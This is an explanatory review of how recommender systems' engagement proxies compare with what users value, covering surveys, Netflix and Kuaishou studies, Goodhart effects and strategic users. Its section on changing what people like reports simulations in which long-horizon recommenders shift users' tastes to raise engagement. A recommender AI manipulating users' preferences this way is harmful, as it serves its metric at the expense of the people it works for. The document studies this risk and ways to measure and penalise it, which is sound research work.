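Her argument about perfect proxies also creates a problem for her demand for external validation, since any measure of what people value will be another proxy. Researchers can still compare measures that have different weaknesses. A click log misses films that people never saw, while a survey of interest depends on how well people predict their own enjoyment. If both measures rank the same system first, their separate faults are less likely to explain the result. If they disagree, the scores alone cannot show which measure is closer to the goal.

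## How well behavioural proxies match what users say they value

To find out whether clicks and watch time track what people value, researchers usually compare them with explicit feedback from users, such as survey answers or presses of a button that asks for less of something.

### One rare signal that gives meaning to the others

Twitter let users mark a tweet "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built a model of value around that option and ran it on data from millions of users. They treat the value of a tweet to a user as a hidden yes-or-no variable, *V*. Clicks, likes, replies and retweets are evidence about *V*, and the quantity they want is

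P(*V* = 1 | everything the user did with the tweet)

which is the probability that she valued the tweet, given her behaviour. Nothing in the log records whether *V* was 1. They get round this by choosing one behaviour as an anchor and assuming they know what it means. Their anchor is "See less often", and they assume that users do not value the tweets they mark this way.

An example with invented numbers shows how one assumption about a button can help interpret users' other behaviour. Suppose users value half of the tweets they see, press the button on 1% of all tweets, and never press it on a tweet they value. All the presses then fall on the other half, so users press the button on 2% of the tweets they don't value. If that rate is the same whatever else they did with the tweet, the number of presses in any group of tweets shows how many of them users don't value.

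| Group of tweets | Number | Presses | Implied number not valued | Implied share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 10,000 | 80 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Retweeted | 10,000 | 10 | 500 | 95% |

A retweet is much better evidence of value than a click, though nobody set a weight for either. Assuming that users value half of all tweets affects the percentages but not the ranking. If users valued 80%, the press rate on the tweets they didn't value would be 5%, and the shares in the last column would be 84% and 98%.

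The general proof is similar. Each combination of behaviours has two unknown frequencies, one for valued tweets and one for unvalued tweets. It also has two known frequencies, one when the user presses the button and one when they don't. These give two equations, which have a single solution as long as valued and unvalued tweets have different chances of a press. Statisticians call this identification, meaning that the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer. Milli and colleagues also assume that pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other behaviours, and that a press is equally strong evidence whatever the user did beforehand.

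The chance of a press may depend on an earlier action, such as opening the tweet. The model then needs the rates at which people open tweets they value and tweets they don't. Milli and colleagues estimate such rates by comparing randomly picked recommendations with the algorithm's picks, assuming that the algorithm's are more often valuable. Suppose users open 10% of the random tweets and 14% of the algorithm's. If they value 30% of the random tweets and 50% of the algorithm's, they must open 24% of the tweets they value and 4% of the others. But if they value 70% of the algorithm's tweets, the rates become 17% and 7%. The designer has to supply the shares of valued tweets, and in this example the estimates depend heavily on them. Milli and colleagues call this step heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

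On Twitter's data, the model learned that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. Twitter's published weights for 2023 instead put replies far above retweets, although those weights also reflected how rare each action was. Unlike a weighted sum, the model could also learn from combinations of behaviours.

Milli and colleagues assessed the model qualitatively, using the social sciences' methods for checking whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. They refused to judge it by its effect on engagement because they argue that engagement and value differ. This is consistent with their argument, but it leaves the ordering plausible but untested. In her doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), Milli describes the method as assuming rationality for just one strong signal. This is a much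 smaller assumption than treating every click as a considered choice.

The choice of anchor signal still determines what "value" means. In the invented example, a bland tweet that annoys nobody gets no presses of the negative-feedback button, so it counts as certainly valued, just like a tweet that changes someone's life. Anchoring the model to a positive signal would give a different notion of value, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

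Separate evidence suggests that negative signals are useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public and leaked company documents and a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. It cites a Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as closing a post, and used its predictions in ranking, answers that posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. However, people also report and block posts strategically, to help a cause or their own account, which breaks the assumption that gives the anchor its meaning.

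### What people say about tweets in their own timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) is an audit that compared an engagement-ranked timeline with a chronological one and one ranked by users' stated preferences. Participants saw tweets from their personalised timelines and said whether they wanted to see tweets of each type. Cunningham and colleagues report that the answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets.

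A gap of 0.18 standard deviations is small. If both sets of answers follow normal curves, a random answer from the lower set falls below one from the higher set about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. A feed chooses among many thousands of posts, so a small difference can still change what it shows, but this figure does not support the idea that people hate most of what engagement ranking picks for them.

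Other evidence suggests that engagement and stated wishes differ most on politics. In a study of Facebook and Twitter posts that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people shared posts about the opposing political group roughly twice as often as posts about their own. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher because of their predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content by different rules from other content.

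A chronological timeline used as a baseline for such comparisons has effects of its own. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Their ordinary feeds ranked posts mainly by engagement but also demoted low-quality ones. Switching to chronological order removes both influences at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

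Ranking by stated preference carries a different risk. A partisan who says she wants fewer posts from the other side will get fewer, which makes her feed more one-sided. Users are asked only what they would like to see, not what would help them understand their opponents or how their reading affects other people. A timeline like the audit's third one can therefore please its users more and still be worse for public debate.

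### Training a ranker on satisfaction answers

Li and colleagues used viewers' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" to train Kuaishou's video ranker. Viewers answer with one tap, choosing satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The uncertain option is meant to keep people without a clear opinion from adding noise.

With more than 10,000 views for every answer, ordinary training would hardly register the answers. Li and colleagues therefore gave them a separate part of the network. This part reads what the main model has worked out about the viewer and the video, but its own errors cannot alter the main model. It learns from pairs, much as Rendle and colleagues' method does, by scoring a video that a user called satisfying above one she called dissatisfying. The whole system then reduces

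total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × questionnaire loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The behaviour loss trains the main model on clicks, viewing and similar records. The alignment loss pushes the main model to score satisfying videos higher than dissatisfying ones, using the questionnaire part as a reference. Only the main model's scores rank the videos. The survey therefore adjusts a ranker that still learns mostly from behaviour, and designers have to choose the size of that adjustment through λ₁ and λ₂.

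Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire's validity by comparing the answers with behaviour. Users engaged more than their own average with videos they called satisfying and less with those they called dissatisfying. This agreement between related measures, which psychologists call convergent validity, rules out the possibility that people tap at random. But the researchers collected the answers because behaviour is a noisy and biased sign of satisfaction, and agreement with behaviour can't show that the answers correct for that noise and bias. The informative cases are the videos that people watched to the end and then called dissatisfying, and a better check would ask those viewers again the next day.

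The live test ran for seven days in two parts of the app, on 5.1% of its main traffic.

| Change against the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

If these changes are relative, a satisfaction rate of 60% would have risen to about 60.6% in the first part. The gains are small, as is usual on a mature platform, but answers and behaviour moved in the same direction. A company can apparently use satisfaction data without losing watch time, at least for a week.

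Li and colleagues go further, claiming that the gains in watch time indicate sustained value rather than short-term optimisation. Seven days is too short to show that, and the meaning of watch time is itself in doubt. The new version also changed the network's structure, so some of the improvement may have come from a better model rather than from the answers. In tests on past data, however, removing the alignment loss made the results worse, which suggests that the new structure does not explain all of the improvement.

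### What Netflix's engagement estimates measure

Another way to judge recommendations is to ask how much they change what people do. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, studied about two million Netflix users in the United States over 35 days in early 2025. In their model, each of about 7,000 titles has a utility for each user on each day:

utility = match with her tastes + bonus if recommended + random term

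The match is a dot product of two vectors, one of which is calculated from the viewer's history. The bonus varies with the title and its place on the home page. The utility of watching nothing consists only of the random term. The viewer picks whichever option has the highest utility, so any positive bonus raises the chance that she watches that title.

Netflix recommends titles that it expects people to like, so recommended titles would get more plays even if recommendations had no influence. To separate the effect of recommendations from users' existing preferences, Zielnicki and colleagues use the random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations so that it can learn from the results. They assume that, after accounting for everything the recommender knew about a user and a title, chance determined whether the user saw the title recommended.

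The model was tested against a five-week experiment in which eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from a chosen category, such as films or unscripted programmes, and fewer other titles. The comparison used diversion ratios, which measure where the lost viewing goes. If the demoted titles lose 100 plays and one promoted title gains 5, its diversion ratio is 5%. The model's ratios correlated with the measured ones at 0.86, which is good evidence that it describes how viewing shifts when the page changes.

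They then used it to simulate how other recommenders would affect engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%, a list of the most popular titles by 12%, and a plain version of matrix factorisation, the approach Netflix used a decade earlier, by 4%.

The study also explains why recommended titles are watched so much. If 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation, recommending it to average users would raise that to about 3 in 1,000. By the study's average proportions, about 16 in 1,000 of the users Netflix actually picks would watch it without a recommendation, and about 30 would with one. Just over half of the gap between 1 and 30 arises because Netflix picks people who were already likely to watch, and most of the rest because those people also respond more strongly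 to the recommendation. The effect a recommendation has on an average user accounts for about 7% of the gap.

These figures matter when plays are treated as preferences, because recommendations help produce the plays. They do not estimate welfare, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about users' benefit. The bonus covers any way a recommendation can raise viewing. A recommendation may introduce a subscriber to a film she will love and would never have found, or it may put another episode in front of her when she meant to go to bed. The model records higher utility in both cases, although only the first would clearly help her in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model. Subscribers also pay nothing extra for each title, so price can't be used to measure how much a play is worth to them.

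Zielnicki and colleagues point out that engagement goes with retention, and that better retention should reflect some benefit to customers. This is reasonable for a service that people can cancel each month. But a 12% fall in the chance of watching could mean many evenings spoiled by a poor choice of films or spent on something else people liked just as much, and the model would give the same 12% in both cases. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor, but this doesn't affect the point.

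### The case for engagement

Retention also provides the best argument for using engagement at all. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as the active choice to use a platform, measured for example by the number of people who visit each month. Someone who comes back the next day has had time to think about whether the last visit was worth it, while someone who taps on the next video seldom has.

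Platforms at the workshop reported that users with chronological feeds spent much less time and returned less often, even after months or years. In the 2020 experiments, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer posts per day. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons used many other signals, so the differences can't be attributed to engagement predictions alone. The experiments also measured effects only on readers, not on the people who write posts.

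Some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. Workshop participants thought that longer and more deliberate actions, such as a long comment, a bookmark or a decision to follow someone, were better predictors. In 2012 YouTube switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for a mixture of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

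Ranking by signals other than engagement sometimes improves retention. Facebook once removed several quality measures, including those that detected clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

A defender of engagement can point out that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results, because experiments on individuals miss the effects on publishers, who change what they write to suit the ranking, and a small average can hide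 a large effect on a few people. For example, a feed full of diet videos may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder even if it is harmless to most users.

Even so, returning is not proof of benefit, since people also return from habit or because their friends are there.

### Surveys as proxies

A survey can pick up things that clicks miss. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards show may like the singer, the show or the dress, and asking them can show which. Surveys can also show that people dislike posts they engage with. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

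Surveys can also draw on a more representative sample than clicks and comments, most of which come from a small share of users on many platforms. A company can put its question to a random selection of people and posts, but the people who reply are not a random sample. If satisfied viewers of a video answer 2% of the time and dissatisfied viewers 1%, a video that satisfies half its viewers will appear to satisfy two thirds of them. Researchers can weight the answers to correct for this, but only if they know what makes people reply.

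The predicted answers that platforms use in ranking are also imprecise. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at around 0.2. If both are normally distributed, the item with the better prediction gets the better answer in about 56 of every 100 pairs. A feed "ranked by satisfaction" is therefore mostly ranked by a rough estimate, though one that is still useful across millions of rankings.

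The wording of survey questions changes the answers. Participants had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether the question was if a post makes the reader angry or if it would make people angry. On five-point scales, almost no one chose a score below four. YouTube responded by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Anyone comparing two platforms' satisfaction figures would need to know that "good" is the second-worst score on that scale.

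Companies may also choose a survey question because of the results it gives. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its measures of misinformation. If so, the agreement is poor evidence that either the survey or the measures are right, since the company selected the question to produce it.

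The timing of a survey question determines how much users have to remember. Kuaishou asks during the video, so viewers don't need to remember anything, but it is too early for them to regret staying up to watch. Meta's survey of bad experiences covered the previous seven days, which allows time for reflection, but people may forget a mild annoyance and remember one vicious comment. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app, which misses users who were unhappy enough not to return.

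Designers could also ask users about sets of options instead of single items. Milli's thesis analyses a person who can limit her options in advance and later chooses among them under temptation. A system that watches only her later choices and ignores temptation can't recover what she wanted beforehand, but it can if it asks her to compare menus. For instance, it could ask whether she would rather open an app with both the tap-repair video and the sensational one, or an app with only the repair video. With 100 items, an approximate answer takes roughly a hundredth as many comparisons as an exact one, ignoring constant factors. The method assumes that she correctly foresees her own weakness, and she would have to answer a great many questions.

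Settings are another way for users to say what they want, but few people change them, so the default has a large effect. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did. When it hid the counts by default and let people turn them back on, 35% left them hidden. A designer who treated the setting as a stated preference would conclude that almost nobody wanted to hide likes, or that about a third of users did, depending on the default.

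### Re-ranking by stated values

Surveys about single posts don't show what a person wants from her feed as a whole. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) let people say this directly, through a browser extension that reorders their X feed to show more or less of the values they choose, such as compassion or humour.

The researchers began with 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a catalogue of what Reddit communities care about. They removed those that a language model couldn't detect in a single post, which left 111. The model then labelled posts from the feeds of 100 users. When two values often appeared in the same posts, with a correlation of 0.6 or more, the researchers kept only one, which left a final library of 78. For each post, the model judges whether a value is absent, weakly present or strongly present.

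To test these judgements, five people rated 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model agreed with their average 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present, ranging from 68.8% to 100% for individual values. On the three-step scale, it was off by 0.45 on average, while a single human rater was off by 0.61 from the average of the other four. So the model labels posts about as well as one ordinary reader. But it learns how people in general would label a post, and a user may have her own idea of what counts as compassion.

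In a study with 257 participants, those who had the whole library could express what they wanted more precisely than those who had only one of the original lists. The researchers also interviewed twelve people, who liked having control and became more aware of the values in their feeds. These findings don't show whether people were better off after a month with the reordered feed.

The method captures aspirations that may never appear in someone's clicks, but it assumes that a post which expresses a value also serves it. A woman who values health could select it and get posts about diets and symptoms, which might make her anxious and keep her from going for a walk. The library of 78 values also leaves out those that no single post can express. "Diversity of Content" was dropped because it describes a whole feed, so users can't ask for a varied one.

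In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that both behaviour and plain descriptions of values are a poor basis for such systems. Preferences mix values with addiction, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Naming a value, such as "compassion", avoids some of this problem but doesn't explain why a person holds the value or how it applies to a new case. They want structured models that include this information. They admit that their alternative is still mostly theoretical, so for now their work is more useful as a criticism of Alexandria than as a replacement for it.

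### Motives inferred by a language model

A language model can also try to work out people's reasons for itself, from what they do on their computers. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to the inversion problem that Kleinberg and Mullainathan described. The software takes screenshots over several days, and a model turns them into factual observations. A second model looks for observations that fit together or conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. It then compares these motives across days to find the ones that recur. One observation can support several motives, so a half-finished draft might suggest both overwork and fear of criticism.

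Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that mainly recorded facts and preferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the inferred motives an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, against −0.37 for the factual statements. The motives scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), so Zhao and colleagues say that their method gains depth without sacrificing accuracy. With only nine people, however, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equally accurate.

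Another weakness of the ratings is that people readily accept general descriptions of their personality as true, as readers of horoscopes do. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion about her. She may be right, but recognising herself in the description doesn't establish that the motive caused her behaviour.

A second study is more persuasive because it tested whether the inferences were useful. Twelve other participants rated 140 actions that a software assistant proposed for their own tasks. When the assistant used the inferred motives, its proposals scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 when it used only facts about the task. Both versions scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The proposals were for work such as writing a report, though, and nobody has shown that the same inferences would improve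 a feed.

Inferring users' motives could correct some of the errors that come from relying on clicks. A language model with access to a user's late-night searches for her symptoms might infer that she clicks on medical headlines because she is frightened, whereas a simpler system would record that she loves medical news. This inference requires far more intimate data than a click log, as well as a normative assumption about which of her actions reflect what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle this, so the assumption now comes from the language model.

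The system detected that one participant spent time both cooking with friends and doing research, and it presented the conflict between them as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not think anything was wrong. Another participant thought the system had described only who she was during her spring break, when it had observed her.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a feed could use such inferences to show fewer boastful posts to someone who compares herself with her peers, which may spare her some misery if the inference is right. If it is wrong, she will miss good news from her friends that she would have wanted to see, and her log will not show the mistake because she cannot click on posts she was never shown.

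## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A proxy that matches what people value fairly well when researchers only observe it can match much less well once a recommender ranks by it. Hildebrandt calls this the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell said much the same about indicators that guide social decisions. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

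Strathern was writing about British universities. In Hildebrandt's account of such cases, researchers learn that their careers depend on publication and citation counts, so they publish more, sometimes repeating an old article with slight changes. New journals open to take the extra articles. Nobody has time to read them all, so managers rely even more on the counts.

Hildebrandt attributes the effect to how people respond to being measured. But a recommender can also make its proxy less reliable by picking items whose scores are too high by chance, by learning from a log that its own choices produced, or by changing what its users like. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

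### Choosing items with lucky scores

Suppose that an item's score equals its value to the user plus a random error, and that value and error both follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the variation in scores then comes from error, so an item's expected value is half its score. An item that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2. The score overstates the value by 1.5 in the first case and by 2 in the second. The general rule is

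expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

A system that picks the highest score from a larger pool finds better items, but it also finds larger errors.

| Items in the pool | Average score of the winner | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The user still gains from the larger pool, but it would be a mistake to take the winning score at face value. A company makes this mistake if it tests a hundred versions of its feed, launches the one with the best result and expects the whole gain to last. This part of the Goodhart effect does not depend on anyone reacting to being measured.

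Designers can correct for it by shrinking each score according to the formula. This leaves the ranking unchanged if every item has the same error variance, but a new video with few responses has a larger error variance than an established one. If the new video scores 3 with an error variance of 2, its expected value is 1.0. An established video that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.33, so it should rank first.

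Rare, large errors do more damage and can make a wider search worse for the user. Suppose one item in 10,000 gets 10 extra points regardless of its value, perhaps because a ring of fake accounts keeps liking it. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 items, the winner's average value is about 2.1, since the pool seldom contains such an item. Widening the pool to 10,000 lowers that average to about 1.1, because the pool then contains at least one faulty item 63% of the time, and a faulty item nearly always wins.

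### Learning from its own choices

Companies usually retrain a recommender on people's responses to items that earlier versions displayed. This can preserve an early mistake even if nobody's taste changes.

Suppose a listener enjoys song A 70% of the time and song B 60% of the time. The system plays each song once and afterwards always plays the one with the higher success rate so far. There is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that she enjoys B but not A in the first round. A then has a success rate of zero, and B's rate can never fall to zero, so the system never plays A again. After a year the log contains thousands of plays of B and one of A. More plays of B cannot correct the mistake, but an occasional random choice could, which is one reason Netflix's random variation is useful.

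One version of Gorman and Armstrong's simulated video recommender starts with no knowledge of its user and has to learn from her responses to its picks. Every day it chooses from 1,000 new videos. It estimates her tastes and weaknesses by generating 1,000 imaginary users and giving more weight to those who would probably have finished the same videos as she did. It then picks the video she seems most likely to finish. At first, users finish fewer than 40% of its picks. As the system learns, that rate rises and users' average result moves towards the loss of 2.4 points per video that a fully informed system causes.

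Another version starts with complete information about users' tastes but none about their weaknesses. At first, it harms users the least of the versions optimised for finished videos. As it learns those weaknesses from the log, it finds videos that users are more likely to finish but enjoy less. Users do worse as its predictions improve, even though the users have not changed.

Gorman and Armstrong give their system the formula that turns tastes and weaknesses into viewing, and a daily supply of random videos keeps its evidence varied. These advantages let it converge on good predictions instead of getting stuck on a second-best song. A real recommender has no such formula, so it may both miss things that people would love and find their weaknesses. The simulation also records only whether a user finished a video, not where she stopped, which a real platform would use.

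### People who notice the system

Hildebrandt uses "adaptive anticipation" for people's habit of sensing how others expect them to behave and adjusting to it. She says this need not involve calculation or deceit. A researcher, for example, may gradually shift her work towards whatever her university counts, until doing so seems normal. Users of a recommender likewise respond to how they think it profiles them, so Hildebrandt doubts that past data predict future behaviour. She adds that users can adapt even if they misunderstand how the system works.

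*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a more deliberate kind of adaptation. In its model, naive users do whatever they enjoy most at the moment, while strategic users also consider how their responses will affect later recommendations. A strategic user who likes a cat video may scroll past it if she expects that watching it will fill her feed with cat videos.

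To find out whether people behave like this, researchers built a music player and recruited 750 participants, of whom 657 remained after exclusions. Everyone listened for two sessions of five minutes. The player chose songs at random, so nothing a participant did could affect the next song. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told a third neither of these things. They also promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study would be used to learn what music people in general like.

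The group that heard about likes pressed "like" or "dislike" on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that heard about listening time. The third group's average was roughly midway between the two. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and spent roughly 18% less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were sifting through songs quickly to train the algorithm, and enjoyed listening somewhat less as a result.

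The evidence for other predictions was weaker. People who were told that listening time counted did not listen for significantly longer or shorter on average. They seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, as a strategic user might, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Promising people recommendations also did not make them respond more strongly to the information about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues found this surprising, because a strategic user has a reason to use that information only if she will get something in return.

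Cen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People pressed fewer likes when the instructions mentioned only listening time, and they used the pause and rewind controls more when they expected recommendations, although nobody had mentioned those controls. Participants who adapted with nothing to gain may have been following habits from other music services, which fits Hildebrandt's account of intuitive adjustment better than the model of a forward-looking planner. The songs were random, which also supports her claim that people can adapt to an algorithm they have misunderstood.

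Some of the adaptation was conscious. After the experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between the sessions. Nearly half reported acting strategically on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored songs they liked, browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. People over 35 adapted too, though younger participants relied more on quick skips.

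It is less clear that such behaviour makes a proxy worse. Cen and colleagues contrast loan applicants, who want approval whether or not they can repay, with listeners, who usually want the system to infer their preferences correctly. If a listener presses "like" to mean "play me more of this" and does not press it for guilty pleasures, her likes become a worse measure of what she enjoys but possibly a better measure of what she wants from the system. The experiment did not test whether recommendations based on these likes would have suited people better.

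But when users adapt to how they think an algorithm works, they can still cause errors in a model trained on data from users with different beliefs. If people who think likes matter rate almost twice as many songs as people who think listening time matters, the absence of a like means something different in each group. A company that changes how it explains its algorithm may therefore have to relearn what its existing signals mean.

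Creators are more like loan applicants, because they want the system to show their work whether or not it suits the viewer. Cen and colleagues cite earlier research in which creators changed what they made and how often they made it. X evidently expects this too, since its code contains labels for posts that press people to reply. The researchers in Hildebrandt's university example are also more like creators than readers, because their careers depend on the score. Her example therefore supports her case more strongly for the people who supply a recommender's content than for its audience.

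### Changing what people like

A recommender can also make its predictions come true by changing its users. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models one reader of news about a single issue. Her prejudice lies between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for), and the articles she sees pull her opinion towards them. The recommender favours the side that earns more clicks but adds some randomness. Depending on her early clicks, she may end up with a feed mostly for or mostly against. Both outcomes are possible if her prejudice lies within

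±(γ/α) × (1 − 2ε)

where γ is the pull of the articles, α is the pull of her prejudice, and ε controls the randomness. If γ and α are equal and ε is 0.1, the range runs from −0.8 to 0.8. A reader who starts mildly in favour, at 0.33, could then end up with a feed mostly against. If ε is 0.4, the range shrinks to ±0.2 and her feed will stay on her own side. In the simulations, the recommender also collected more clicks from people with more extreme opinions, so a system that pursues clicks would gain if its readers became more extreme.

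A system can increase engagement by changing what people respond to, even if nobody instructs it to manipulate them. Suppose a viewer gives 0.6 points of engagement to a news report and 0.5 to an angry commentary, but each commentary raises her response to the next one by 0.1. A system that maximises only her next response shows her five news reports and scores 3.0 points. A system that plans five steps ahead shows her five commentaries and scores 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.5. Reinforcement learning trains systems in the second way, to maximise total reward over a sequence of actions.

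In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a recommender system will change users' preferences before releasing it. They point out that ordinary engagement measures place no value on the preferences themselves, so a system could replace all of a user's preferences and still appear to perform well.

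One way to forecast how users' tastes will change under a new recommender is to simulate their choices. The method starts with a log of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, as a list of numbers, and an assumed formula converts those numbers into the probability that she will choose each item. Training adjusts these estimates until the formula predicts the choices in the log. To test the new recommender, its designers have it produce a list, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to her history and estimate her preferences again. Repeating these steps many times produces the forecast.

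The designers also need to decide which preference changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues start from changes they consider fairly safe instead of defining bad ones directly. They ask how much a user would have valued the items she chose under her initial preferences, and under the preferences she would have developed with a random recommender (they call these changes natural shifts). The system is rewarded for items that score well on both of these measures and on the preferences she has when she chooses. The table shows the average totals in their simulation when the system could train directly on the simulated users.

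| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Their eventual choices had about zero value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few platforms would agree.

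All of these users were simulated. Their tastes were points on a circle, and these drifted towards preferences that the users expected their feeds to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable in two parts of the circle, which gave the system an incentive to shift their tastes there. They say that they chose a setting in which this incentive would operate, and that real users may change in more complicated ways. Their results show that the method can find and reduce a large shift in preferences in a simulation designed to produce one.

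Even in that world, the estimates were sometimes badly wrong. For the long-horizon system without a penalty, the learned model estimated the value of users' choices, measured by their "natural" tastes, at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked that system below the one with the penalty. A team could therefore use such a model to choose between two systems, but a positive estimate would be weak evidence that a system is safe.

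### Changes that people want

A random recommender is an odd standard for natural changes in preference. Someone who comes to love opera because a music service kept recommending it may be delighted by the change, but the method may classify it as harmful. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless ones.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that designers cannot distinguish welcome changes in people's preferences from unwelcome ones without asking what people think of their own preferences, attitudes they call meta-preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe service that gradually changed his taste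 would be helping him. People also care about how their preferences change, and may welcome an interest that grows out of reading but resent the same interest if a company planted it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before making a recommendation likely to change someone, much as films carry classifications so that viewers know what to expect. It could also show a user the preferences it has inferred and let her reject any that are wrong. If she watched several musicals from the 1970s for a school project, she could say so before the system built her feed around them. Lyngs and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that systems might model both their long-term effects on people's lives and people's preferences about that influence.

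These proposals get closer to the real objection to manipulation than the random baseline does. They are harder to apply, because few users answer questions and inferring meta-preferences from behaviour requires the same kind of normative assumption as inferring ordinary preferences. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable, so an answer about them might remain useful for longer than an answer about a single video. But they concede that a system could get around consent by changing the meta-preferences first.

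### How far real feeds move people

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. Experiments on political attitudes provide some evidence. The chronological feeds that Facebook and Instagram tested in 2020 had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other major attitudes over three months, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024).

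Two other experiments found slight effects, according to Partnership on AI's reading list. People who followed news sources from the opposing side on Facebook for a month became slightly less polarised. So did people whom researchers paid to leave Facebook for four weeks, and they also reported slightly higher well-being.

Stronger differences in content can have larger effects. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes an online experiment in which 750 people used different news recommenders or none. Prolonged use of a recommender that favoured negative stories increased affective polarisation (hostility towards political opponents). A recommender with a balanced tone brought people's political positions closer together over time.

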